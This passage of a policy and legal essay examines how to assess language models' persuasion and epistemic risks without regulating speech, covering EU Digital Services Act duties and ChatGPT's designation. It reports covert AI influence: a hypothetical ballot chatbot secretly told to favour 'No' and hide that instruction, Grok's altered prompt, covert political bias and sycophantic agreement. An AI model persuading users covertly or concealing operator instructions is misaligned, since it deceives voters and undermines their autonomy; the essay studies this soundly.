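# Assessing the persuasion and epistemic risks of language models without regulating speech

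## What is assessed, and how an assessment can become control of speech

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue and answer text. Most people encounter one as a chatbot. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information and 13% use them to get news. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information.

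Language models can influence the people who ask them questions, so governments, developers and academics have begun to assess how much the models change what people believe and how heavy reliance on them affects public reasoning. This work is awkward because most of the speech being assessed is lawful, and much of it concerns matters on which citizens are entitled to disagree. An official who tries to rate a model's influence can therefore end up rating the opinions it expresses.

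### Persuasion, manipulation and epistemic harm

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, by fair or unfair means. Doctors and advertisers both practise it, and *Can AI persuade us?* (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan) treats it as fundamental to how modern societies work. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. Its opposite, rational persuasion, works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

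El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the fullest definition of manipulation for language models in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to convince someone to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. It must do this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Lying can meet this definition, but so can playing on a widow's grief to sell her life insurance, even if every statement is true.

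By using the word "likely", El-Sayed and colleagues focus on what a program's output tends to do, which an assessor can at least test. Philosophers usually say that a manipulator intends to manipulate, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) keeps that element in the phrase "deliberately subverting honesty, transparency, and human autonomy". That is harder to assess, because it is difficult to know what a program intends, if it intends anything.

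Even so, harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Researchers still disagree about how to tell the two apart, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and some assessors don't try to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats any significant shift of opinion as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation". By that measure, a chatbot that corrects someone's misreading of a tax rule by showing them the rule does as badly as one that frightens them into a new opinion.

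El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation wrongs a person even if that person ends up better off, and honest argument can end badly. For example, a parent persuaded by good evidence to serve a child a nutritious meal may not know that the child is allergic to it. The distinction matters a great deal in politics, because finding harm in the outcome of a political argument requires someone to decide which opinion is the bad outcome. An assessor who looks for harm in the process can mostly avoid that judgment.

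Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability, alone or together, to form well-founded beliefs, and it can occur without anyone trying to persuade them. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) use the related term "epistemic risks" for threats to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes effects on individuals, who may hand their learning and reasoning over to a model, from effects on a community, whose standards of justification can fall when enough of its members do so. A person whose beliefs are all true could still suffer epistemic harm if they could no longer say why they held them.

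### Three routes to harm

**An operator uses a model to move opinion on purpose.** The company that runs a chatbot can give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally do not see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The change was easy to notice because the subject came up in conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" of the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The prompts later appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, according to The Decoder (2025).

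Outsiders can also use a model to write political messages. Hinds and colleagues describe accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI tools to write polarising posts for both ends of the political spectrum. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) indicate that models are more persuasive than skilled people. If so, a campaign with the strongest model could beat a rival that has better arguments.

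**An assistant sways its users without anyone intending it.** In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) forced six models to pick a side on 220 contested questions. Then, in a fresh conversation, a user who leaned one way asked for help thinking the question through. The replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the side the model had picked, compared with 16% when the two agreed. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view of its own.

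On public policy, three of the six models agreed with whatever position the user took, one promoted its own, and two mostly declined to reach a verdict. Pradhan and colleagues attribute these differences to training, whether or not the developers intended them. Agreeing with users also influences them, since they leave more confident without having encountered a new argument.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a slant of this kind, "covert political bias", in which a model adds caveats to one side's claims or scrutinises them harder. It notes that users will often struggle to detect this bias in any single answer. Unintended influence is not, strictly speaking, persuasion, but an assessor can measure its effect on beliefs in the same way.

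**People slowly lose independent reasoning and diversity of views.** This can happen even when no answer is slanted. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people who hold a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it, which is harmless enough when the claim is about where to shop. Across a population, the worry is that people's ideas become more alike. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research in which writers who took ideas from a language model produced stories that were individually more creative but more similar to each other. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, extends the concern to politics, where polls and votes would partly reflect the models' output if models shape what people want before anyone asks them.

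The evidence that language models harm people's reasoning is thinner than the evidence that they persuade people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich that links frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking. This correlation does not show that the tools cause weaker thinking, because people who dislike hard thinking may use them more often.

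### The ballot chatbot

Suppose a state asks its voters whether to cap yearly rent increases, and a popular chatbot answers questions about the measure. The chatbot's operator opposes the cap. Without the voters' knowledge, the operator has instructed the chatbot in its system prompt to favour the No side wherever this will not look odd, and never to mention the instruction.

Voters already ask chatbots for help with their ballots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) reports that Mia Taylor photographed her Los Angeles County ballot and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whom to vote for. It also describes how Rikki Powers in Baltimore spent an hour on a ballot with Claude, compared with about twenty hours of research the time before. Ash, Galletta and Opocher also built an honest version of the product for California's November 2024 election. Their chatbot, BallotBot,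 was meant to give voters official information on three ballot measures.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest test of how much a hidden instruction would achieve. For eight weeks, a chatbot with one undisclosed change to its instructions argued against its users' views on a universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Expressed as a vote on a ballot proposal, the effect was about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation produced a 21-point effect. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports double-digit shifts on a 100-point scale in an earlier experiment on a real Massachusetts ballot measure, but Nature Asia (2025) notes that those participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

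So the operator would probably gain little from people who use the chatbot for recipes and emails. A voter who asks about the rent cap is different, because that voter gives the chatbot an opening to discuss politics, which Velez and colleagues' chatbot mostly had to wait for. Velez and colleagues reply that such conversations are rare, and that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to have settled opinions. Both points are fair, but they offer little reassurance about a voter who is filling out a ballot and has no idea about item seven.

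An assessor can find out a good deal about this chatbot without any view on rent caps:

- Is the line in the system prompt? Someone with access can read it.
- Did the operator tell users? The product and its terms will show this.
- Does the chatbot treat the two sides alike? A tester can ask for the best case for Yes and the best case for No, then compare length, caveats and sources.
- Does it move votes? A researcher can randomly give some voters the chatbot with the line and others the same chatbot without it, and compare how they intend to vote.
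- Does it quote the measure correctly? The text is public.

A workable test of whether a question is neutral is whether an assessor who wants the rent cap and one who opposes it would reach the same answer. Many questions fail this test, including whether the voters who moved to No ended up closer to the truth, whether the claim that caps shrink the housing supply deserves more room than the claim that they keep tenants in their homes, and whether a forecast of rents ten years out is misleading. Comparing the Yes and No answers can show only that the treatment is uneven. To call it unfair, the assessor must also judge whether the evidence is uneven.

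Published tests often mix the two kinds of question. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection". A critic can check the 36% figure against the record, but the 90% figure also includes judgements about which sources are good and what counts as bias, on which the two assessors of the rent cap might well disagree.

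A measured effect also doesn't show whether anyone was wronged. Suppose the chatbot moves five voters in a hundred to No. If the hidden line moved them, the operator has wronged them whatever the merits of the cap, but if an honest chatbot moved the same number by showing them the official text, nobody has been wronged.

### Measuring, reporting and requiring a change

An authority can do three things about the ballot chatbot. It can measure the effect, as the AI Security Institute measured voters' use of chatbots, and ask nothing of any company. It can require the operator to report, as the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and report on the risks of their services. Or it can require a change, such as removing the hidden line. Only the third directly restricts what the chatbot may tell people, but a duty to report costs a company money,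 makes it speak, and shows it what the authority would like to see less of.

Publishing an assessment can, in practice, have the effect of regulating speech. Imagine an agency that publishes a league table of chatbots by how far they push voters towards No. Even without an order, a company that sells to the government will probably change its chatbot to improve its ranking. American developers already work under pressure of this sort. Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic advertising its model's political neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI". Tech Policy Press discusses similar accusations from the right alongside Senator Mark Warner's letters asking companies what they were doing to protect elections. Content regulation therefore means official pressure or formal rules that restrict expression because of its subject, message or viewpoint. A company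 that writes rules for its own model is not regulating content in this sense. Anthropic, for instance, tests Claude against its own election policy with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Such a policy would become content regulation if an official made it a condition of doing business.

It also matters what a rule restricts. Chinese officials have tested language models to weed out criticism of the government and to ensure that the models embody "core socialist values", according to Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025). That rule restricts viewpoint, and its equivalent in the rent debate would forbid the chatbot to argue against the cap. A rule can also restrict a subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini train them to avoid political questions that could expose biases.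 A state that made this compulsory would favour neither side of the rent debate, but it would shut down BallotBot along with the dishonest chatbot.

Other rules leave the message alone, at least on paper. A content-neutral measure applies whatever the message says:

- **Technique.** The EU's AI Act prohibits harmful manipulation. The draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote was aimed at "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm.
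- **Concealment.** The same Act requires labels on certain AI-generated content. A rule of this type could make the operator reveal the hidden line and leave it free to argue for No in the open.
- **Product design.** A regulator could forbid companies to tune a companion chatbot for the time users spend on it, since the International AI Safety Report links products built for engagement to psychological dependence.

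The rule on technique is the easiest of these to misuse, because someone has to decide what counts as manipulative. An official who supports the cap may see every warning about housing shortages as an appeal to fear. A duty to disclose an instruction leaves that official much less room for judgment.

### Company power and state power

If nobody acts, influence over opinion stays with the few companies that run the popular chatbots, and the public learns that a chatbot is covertly promoting a view only when someone does it clumsily, as with Grok. The market provides some check. Participants in Velez and colleagues' covert group found the chatbot more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it. But these differences were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and users can only respond to bias they notice. Velez and colleagues add that an effect as small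 as the one they found could matter in a close election.

If the state acts, it may acquire the same influence. Index on Censorship reports growing unease that vaguely worded AI laws invite abuse by public authorities as well as by companies. It had earlier campaigned successfully against a British plan to make platforms remove content that was "legal but harmful". Some politicians doubt that a chatbot's output raises any question of free speech. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," said Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, after Grok had insulted Polish politicians. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of the Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, argues that heavy restrictions on what a chatbot may tell people narrow the range of perspectives they can get. His focus on users seems the better approach, because a voter who asks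 about the rent cap has an interest in hearing the case for No, whether a person or a chatbot makes it.

Leaving chatbots alone is not neutral, either. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, makes this point about search engines in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test in which chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. But the government is poorly placed to judge the ballot chatbot's answers, because it may have drafted the rent cap or may be campaigning against it. Voters who distrust one chatbot can switch to another, but they could not avoid a bad rule that way because it would apply to every chatbot.

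## What European and international law lets a regulator require

Even if a government should not judge a chatbot's answers, it can make the company examine its own product and then check how well the company did so. The European Union took this approach in the Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers had social networks and search engines in mind, but in August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, brought ChatGPT under the strictest part of the Act. OpenAI's new duties begin around January 2027.

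Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires the companies that run them to assess certain risks, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The European Commission enforces both.

### What companies must assess and reduce

Under Article 34, a company must look for "systemic risks" that arise from the design or functioning of its service, or from how people use it. The text that the Council of the European Union published lists four kinds:

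- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression;
- negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security";
- negative effects to do with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The company has to weigh how severe and how probable each risk is. The Act suggests also considering how many people the harm could reach and how hard it would be to undo. The company looks for causes in its own service, such as its recommendation algorithms, advertising, moderation and terms of use, and considers whether outsiders are manipulating the service with fake accounts. It must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

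If the ballot chatbot that secretly favours the No side had 45 million European users, and one member state held a referendum on rents, the chatbot's operator would clearly have to assess the risk to the vote. "Civic discourse" is harder to apply, because the Act never defines it. The recital on this kind of risk, an introductory paragraph that explains the law but imposes no duties of its own, only repeats the phrase and adds "democratic processes". Liberties, a European civil-rights group, proposes identifying the features of public debate that help a democracy work well and treating threats to them as the risk. That gives assessors a starting point, though they could still disagree about whether a furious referendum campaign is a healthy debate or a damaged one.

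Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures. The company must tailor them to the risks it found and pay particular attention to their effect on fundamental rights. The article lists eleven examples, and most concern systems, such as changing the interface, testing algorithms, adjusting how advertisements appear, giving users more information and marking deepfakes. Only one mentions removing content, particularly illegal hate speech and cyber violence.

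Recital 84 strongly suggests that the rules affect lawful speech more than a reader of the two articles alone might conclude. Under the recital, companies should also focus on information that "is not illegal, but contributes to the systemic risks", and pay particular attention to misleading or deceptive content, including disinformation. An assessment that ignored everything lawful would miss most of the risks to an election. For example, a person who posts that a rent cap would cancel existing leases is wrong but has probably broken no law, and a thousand fake accounts repeating the claim could still distort a referendum.

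The Digital Services Act uses the word "disinformation" only in its recitals, but *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main systemic risks.

### Husovec's red line

Companies therefore have to assess lawful content that misleads people. In *The Digital Services Act’s red line*, Husovec (2024), who teaches law at the London School of Economics, examines what the Commission can make them do about it. Critics had warned that the Commission would become a "Ministry of Truth". Husovec replies that the Act does not authorise this, although someone could abuse it in this way.

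He first distinguishes the two articles. Article 34 prescribes a procedure, while Article 35 imposes substantive obligations and is narrower in scope. A company need not act on every risk it has assessed or treat all risks alike. So although disinformation belongs in the assessment, that does not determine what the Commission may order.

The Commission may order only what its powers allow, and Husovec bases this limit on the principle of legality. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, allows limits on a right only if a law provides for them. National and European parliaments decide which speech is illegal. The Act gives the Commission the job of making those decisions effective online, but no power to write content rules of its own. If the Commission told a company which lawful claims to suppress, it would be an executive doing a legislature's work, and it would also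 be using a power that the member states never gave the EU. Husovec adds that even a proportionate restriction is unlawful if the body imposing it has no authority to do so.

On one reading of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission may make content-specific demands only about illegal content. It can ask for removals, reduced reach or even numerical targets, as long as it respects fundamental rights and the Act's ban on general monitoring of users. Where the content is lawful, or lawful and unlawful material are mixed together, its demands must be content-neutral. For example, it could ask a platform to give users more control over what they see, limit inauthentic accounts, or install "circuit breakers" that slow down any post spreading unusually fast. To impose stricter measures, it has to separate out the illegal part, such as war propaganda, and act on that.

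Husovec reads the Act's crisis mechanism as letting the Commission act faster, without giving it greater powers than usual. He accepts that neutral measures will sometimes be too weak, but that doesn't expand the Commission's powers either. He says the evidence should then go to parliaments, which can change the law and answer to courts and voters for doing so.

The line also binds only the Commission. A company can still ban lawful falsehoods under its own terms of use, and this is the main way around the argument.

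The distinction works fairly well for the ballot chatbot. The Commission could ask the operator to test whether the hidden instruction shifts votes and to tell users about it, but could not ask the operator to stop the chatbot from saying that rent caps shrink the housing supply. However, the distinction rests on the reading of one scholar, Husovec. *Disinformation dilemma*, an article on political satire, finds the Act vague about how far platforms must restrict harmful disinformation, and interprets its requirements as going beyond clearly illegal content. This matters for satire because a fake video of a politician that some viewers take as a joke can deceive others.

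### Fact-checks, advertising money and voluntary codes

Husovec lists fact-checking and labelling among the content-neutral measures, though he concedes that even a fact-check restricts somebody's expression to some extent. The classification is awkward because he calls a measure content-specific when the meaning of the information triggers it. A fact-check seems to fit that definition, since someone reads a claim, decides that it is false and attaches a note.

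He seems to rely on a second distinction, between suppressing a claim and helping people judge it. A label leaves the claim in place. This distinction is sensible, but it isn't the same as neutrality, and it also requires that officials not choose the claims or decide the verdicts. The Commission could require a platform to offer fact-checks and leave those decisions to others. If officials supplied the list of claims to be checked, the label would become a government verdict on lawful speech.

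Chatbots make this even harder. On a social network, someone other than the post's author writes the note beneath it. A chatbot writes both the claim and any correction in the same answer, so requiring it to add corrections would mean requiring it to change its answer.

Demonetisation means cutting off a publisher's advertising revenue. Husovec treats it as suppression, so the Commission may not demand it against lawful content. But Recital 88 of the Act lists "discontinuing advertising revenue for specific information" among the steps that companies should consider, and does not say that the information must be illegal. The same recital mentions making "authoritative information sources" more visible, which for a chatbot would affect which sources it cites. The recital can be consistent with the red line because it addresses companies, which may choose measures that the Commission cannot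 impose. Even so, a company that expects the Commission to review its choices may feel pressure to adopt these measures.

Voluntary codes of conduct on disinformation and hate speech raise the same problem on a larger scale. Husovec doubts that such codes should contain any targets tied to lawful content, such as a promise to demonetise all "pro-Kremlin disinformation". If the Commission could not demand this under Article 35, it should not obtain it through a code. Yet *Are Risks the New Rights?* (Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte, 2025) reports that the existing codes suggest demonetising, filtering, blocking or de-indexing harmful but legal content.

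Companies are under considerable pressure to sign a code. Article 35 lists cooperation through codes as a safeguard, and independent auditors check whether signatories keep their commitments. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are just as good. The Commission can also publish guidance. Its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), for example, deal with risks to elections. Such guidance is not binding, but the Commission both writes it and enforces the law.

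Officials have sometimes bypassed codes and guidance. During riots in France in July 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, suggested that platforms could face shutdowns if they failed to crack down on problematic content. He retreated after civil-society groups objected, according to Barata and Calvet-Bademunt (2023), in *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning*. Later that year he wrote to several platforms urging them to remove violent content and misinformation about the war between Israel and Hamas. Neither step followed the Act's procedures, and on Husovec's reading the Commission could not have ordered platforms to remove lawful content. Courts could use Husovec's distinction to strike down such an order, but they cannot review an informal request if the company complies instead of going to court.

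### The three-part test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that most states have joined, protects freedom of expression and allows states to restrict it only if they meet three conditions. The European Convention on Human Rights sets very similar conditions, and EU judges must interpret the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights in light of that convention.

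First, a law must provide for the restriction. The law must be precise enough for people to foresee, to a reasonable degree, the consequences of their actions, and it may not give officials unfettered discretion. It does not have to be perfectly precise. In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that many laws are inevitably somewhat vague because they have to keep up with changing circumstances.

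The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim. The Covenant lists the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. States usually meet this requirement easily. But the list does not include keeping the public's beliefs accurate, and Husovec cites the free-speech organisation Article 19 for the view that falsity alone never justifies a restriction.

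Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The state has to choose the least intrusive measure that would achieve the aim. This condition applies to the law itself and to each decision an official makes under it.

Two hypothetical rules for the ballot chatbot show how the test works. The first would require an operator to tell users about any standing instruction to favour a side in a public vote. This rule would probably pass, because an operator can easily know whether it has complied, the aim is to protect voters' right to choose freely, and the operator can keep arguing for No. The second would prohibit chatbots from harming civic discourse. No operator could know in advance what that forbids, and the safest response would be to make the chatbot refuse to discuss the referendum, which goes well beyond what the aim requires.

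Article 34 is worded as vaguely as the second rule, but it imposes a duty to assess. Defenders of the Act argue that precision matters much less when a state asks a company to study its own systems than when it punishes a speaker, and that loose wording lets the regulator and the companies learn together as the technology changes. Critics reply that Article 35 requires companies to mitigate the risks they identify under Article 34, so the vague wording affects more than the assessment.

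### Risk in place of rights

The most developed version of this criticism comes from Del Campo and her co-authors at CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires. They point out that a company may do things that a state may not. A website for dog owners can allow only pictures of puppies without putting anyone's rights at stake, but a state that imposed the same rule would have to justify it. They think that content decisions under the Act are becoming more like state restrictions, because companies make them in response to a legal duty, and that the three-part test should therefore apply.

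They mainly object that risk management pushes rights aside. The Act borrows its method from UN principles on business and human rights, under which companies look only for risks to human rights. But the Act lists harm to fundamental rights as one risk alongside harm to elections, public security and health. Freedom of expression used to be the limit that every measure had to respect, and now companies also weigh it against the other items on the list.

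The test of proportionality is also different. Under human-rights law it is whether a milder measure would have worked, but under Article 35 it is whether the safeguard is proportionate to a risk that the company itself has estimated. The higher the company's estimate, the harsher the safeguard it can defend. Del Campo and colleagues add that the Act assesses a platform's conduct in bulk, so nobody checks whether a particular removal was necessary. This is a strong point, but it leaves out that Article 35 requires particular consideration of fundamental rights, and that Recital 86 says companies should avoid unnecessary restrictions and give particular consideration to freedom of expression.

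Companies' incentives may matter more than the wording of the law. A company that does too little can expect a fine. Del Campo and colleagues knew of no investigation into a company for going too far in protecting public health or civic discourse, and they did not expect one. Companies therefore have an incentive to exaggerate the risks and restrict more than they need to.

Enforcement since then gives a partial answer. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists a €120 million fine for X, over failures in its public archive of advertisements and other breaches, and a €200 million fine for the shopping site Temu, which had not properly assessed the risks of illegal products. The Commission has also issued preliminary findings about addictive design on Instagram and Facebook. Husovec's line allows targets like these, and none of them involves punishing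 a company for tolerating lawful opinions. But a list of fines can't show how much lawful speech companies restricted to avoid being fined.

Official guidance has not helped companies judge when their safeguards are excessive. The Act requires a board of national regulators to publish a yearly report on the main risks and the best ways to reduce them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critical study of the first such report, finds that the report lists safeguards without evaluating whether they are reasonable, proportionate or effective.

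Over-restriction is probably a greater danger with chatbots than with social networks. A platform that removes or demotes a user's post has to give reasons, and the user can appeal. These remedies are slow and cover only individual cases, but they do produce complaints. If a company trains its chatbot to give vague answers about rents, no user receives a notice, because no post has been removed, and few will realise that the chatbot could have given a fuller answer.

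Barata and Calvet-Bademunt illustrate the possible effects of this vagueness with a 2023 Commission study that applied the Act's risk framework to Russian disinformation. The study treated "anything published" by a Kremlin-aligned party as a potential source of systemic risk, and a person could count as aligned just by repeating the Kremlin's narratives in original posts. Its examples of problematic content included the claim that Europe would run out of gas in the winter. The forecast was wrong, but many people with no connection to Russia had the same worry.

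The study measured how many people might have seen such material and inferred a severe risk from that. Barata and Calvet-Bademunt object that it gave no clear evidence that exposure had caused harm outside the platforms, and that it did not apply the three-part test. They also note that the Commission is a political body, unlike the independent regulators that apply the Act at national level. Husovec also criticises the study, arguing that figures on the spread of disinformation can justify teaching people to recognise it, but can justify suppression only if the researchers have separated the lawful material from the unlawful.

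### The accusation from Washington

*The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), a staff report from the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee, goes much further in its criticism. It argues that the Act forces platforms to censor speech worldwide and so encroaches on Americans' free speech. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) followed in February. By then the committee had subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments.

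The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) centrally alleges that the Commission pressured platforms to change their moderation rules in more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020. The committee argues that because those rules apply worldwide, the pressure restricted Americans' constitutionally protected speech. Freedom Research, a site sympathetic to the committee, says the meetings also covered fact-checking, elections and the demonetisation of conservative news outlets, and that companies reached a "consensus" under strong pressure.

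The executive branch has joined in by instructing US diplomats in Europe to push back against the Act, according to *Our reaction to US pressure on the Digital Services Act* (2026) by Bits of Freedom. The Dutch digital-rights group was replying to the second House report, which had named it among the "censorious" NGOs.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, dismissed the allegations as "pure nonsense" and "completely unfounded." Thunder quotes this reply in *Republican House Judiciary Committee Report Documents Political Censorship in EU* to complain that Regnier said so little. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, had given a fuller answer in 2022, shortly before the EU adopted the Act. She said that she did not want a Ministry of Truth, and that the EU's actions therefore did not focus on assessing content. The committee's Democratic members replied to the first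 report in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which describes the Act as requiring companies to remove illegal content, much as American law does with child sexual abuse material and copyright violations.

The Democrats' description is accurate but omits Recital 84 and the question of lawful content. The Republican charge has a timing problem. If the pressure began in 2020, the Digital Services Act cannot have compelled companies at the time, because the EU adopted it two years later. For those earlier years, the committee describes officials who might later regulate companies persuading them through meetings and voluntary commitments. That deserves scrutiny, and it resembles what Husovec warns about in the codes. But officials could do the same without the Act, which at least requires companies to put their assessments in writing.

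### Letting civil society set the standards

Niklas Eder, a legal scholar, supports systemic risk assessment but accepts much of what the critics say about the state. He compares moderation with carbon emissions because both affect people who never chose to deal with the company, which makes them a public matter that a state may regulate. Officials can measure carbon dioxide and set a limit, but they have no comparable measure of damage to public debate. A government that set such a limit would also be shaping the debate that decides whether it stays in power. Eder therefore concludes that public authorities should not define the concrete standards.

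Eder does not want to leave them to the companies either. Users agree to a platform's terms of use, but a distorted election can also harm people who have never used the platform. He would therefore give the leading role to civil-society organisations. Companies would have to consult them and explain what they did with the advice. The Commission, the board of national regulators and the auditors would check that the companies had done so, and each round of assessments would build on the one before. Councils of outside members could turn competing demands into proposals that a company can carry out.

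Recital 90 of the Act offers some support for Eder's proposal, since it says that companies should test their assumptions with the groups most affected by the risks and by the safeguards. The proposal also fits well with Husovec's argument, because the Commission would supervise a procedure and leave the content of the standards alone.

But it does not remove the political choice. In the rent referendum, the tenants' union and the landlords' association are both civil society. Whoever decides which to consult, and how to weigh a hundred tenants' groups against three landlords' groups, has a good deal of influence over the result. Bits of Freedom's appearance in the House report also suggests that an organisation that helps to set standards looks like an arm of the regulator to people who already distrust the process. A company could reduce both problems by consulting opponents in equal numbers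 and publishing what each asked for, but Eder's scheme would need a rule requiring this.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

All of this concerned social media until 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". It was the first generative AI service covered by these rules, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The figure was 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were in the category before ChatGPT.

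ChatGPT's user numbers were never in doubt, but it was unclear whether it legally counted as a search engine. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and that returns results "in any format". In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT clearly meets this definition when it looks things up online. It answers in a paragraph rather than Google's traditional list of links, but "any format" covers both. They also cite a recital of the AI Act, which says that chatbots can serve as search engines if they search the web and combine what they find into a single answer.

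Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it answers from its training alone, because people use it for the same purpose and the model has absorbed much of the internet. This is less convincing, because the definition refers to searching websites, and a model that answers from its training doesn't search any. The recital they cite also describes a chatbot that does search. According to a figure they quote, about 46% of ChatGPT queries use the search function, so the question affects more than half of queries.

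The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to prompts "including by searching the web". It adds that the Commission will be able to investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system".

How much of ChatGPT the Digital Services Act covers may depend on what counts as a related system. Article 34 tells companies to assess their service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. They also mention a possible counter-precedent, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and left out its messaging service. Even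 if the argument fails, they say, Article 34 still allows a look at how the model works, from its training data to how it ranks and cites sources.

The ballot chatbot example suggests that strictly separating ChatGPT's searches from its other answers would make little sense for persuasion. When a voter asks about a rent cap, ChatGPT usually determines automatically whether to search the web first, and the voter may not notice. A hidden instruction to favour No could affect the answer in either case, because the same model would be following it. An assessment that covered only searches would leave out evidence of the same instruction's effect on other answers. However, OpenAI can fairly argue, under the first condition of the three-part test, that it should know in advance which functions its duties cover, and "where applicable" does not specify them.

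Under Article 33, the duties apply four months after the Commission notifies a company. Four months from 31 August is the end of December, which is why the Commission writes "by January 2027" and PPC Land "the end of December". OpenAI must have its first risk assessment ready by then. The assessment must cover advertising, which reached ChatGPT's European users in August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that it should also examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers. The designation also gives outside researchers a right to request data.

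Other chatbots come under Articles 34 and 35 only if they reach the user threshold themselves or operate inside a service that has. Grok is covered because it is part of X, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation algorithms in January 2026. A chatbot that a campaign built for one referendum in one country would almost certainly have too few users to be covered, even if it misled all of them.

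## What the First Amendment allows in the United States

An American state that copied Article 34 of the Digital Services Act would have to defend it under a stricter test than Europe's. The First Amendment bars federal and state governments from "abridging the freedom of speech". When a law singles out speech by its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest, and it rarely succeeds. Rules on commercial speech, such as advertising, face an easier test called intermediate scrutiny.

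Many of the relevant rulings decide only whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while a lawsuit continues. A judge who grants one finds that the challenger will probably win, but does not issue a final judgment.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

The First Amendment dispute is about which people's rights the government restricts when it controls a chatbot's answers. Hardly anyone argues that the chatbot has rights of its own.

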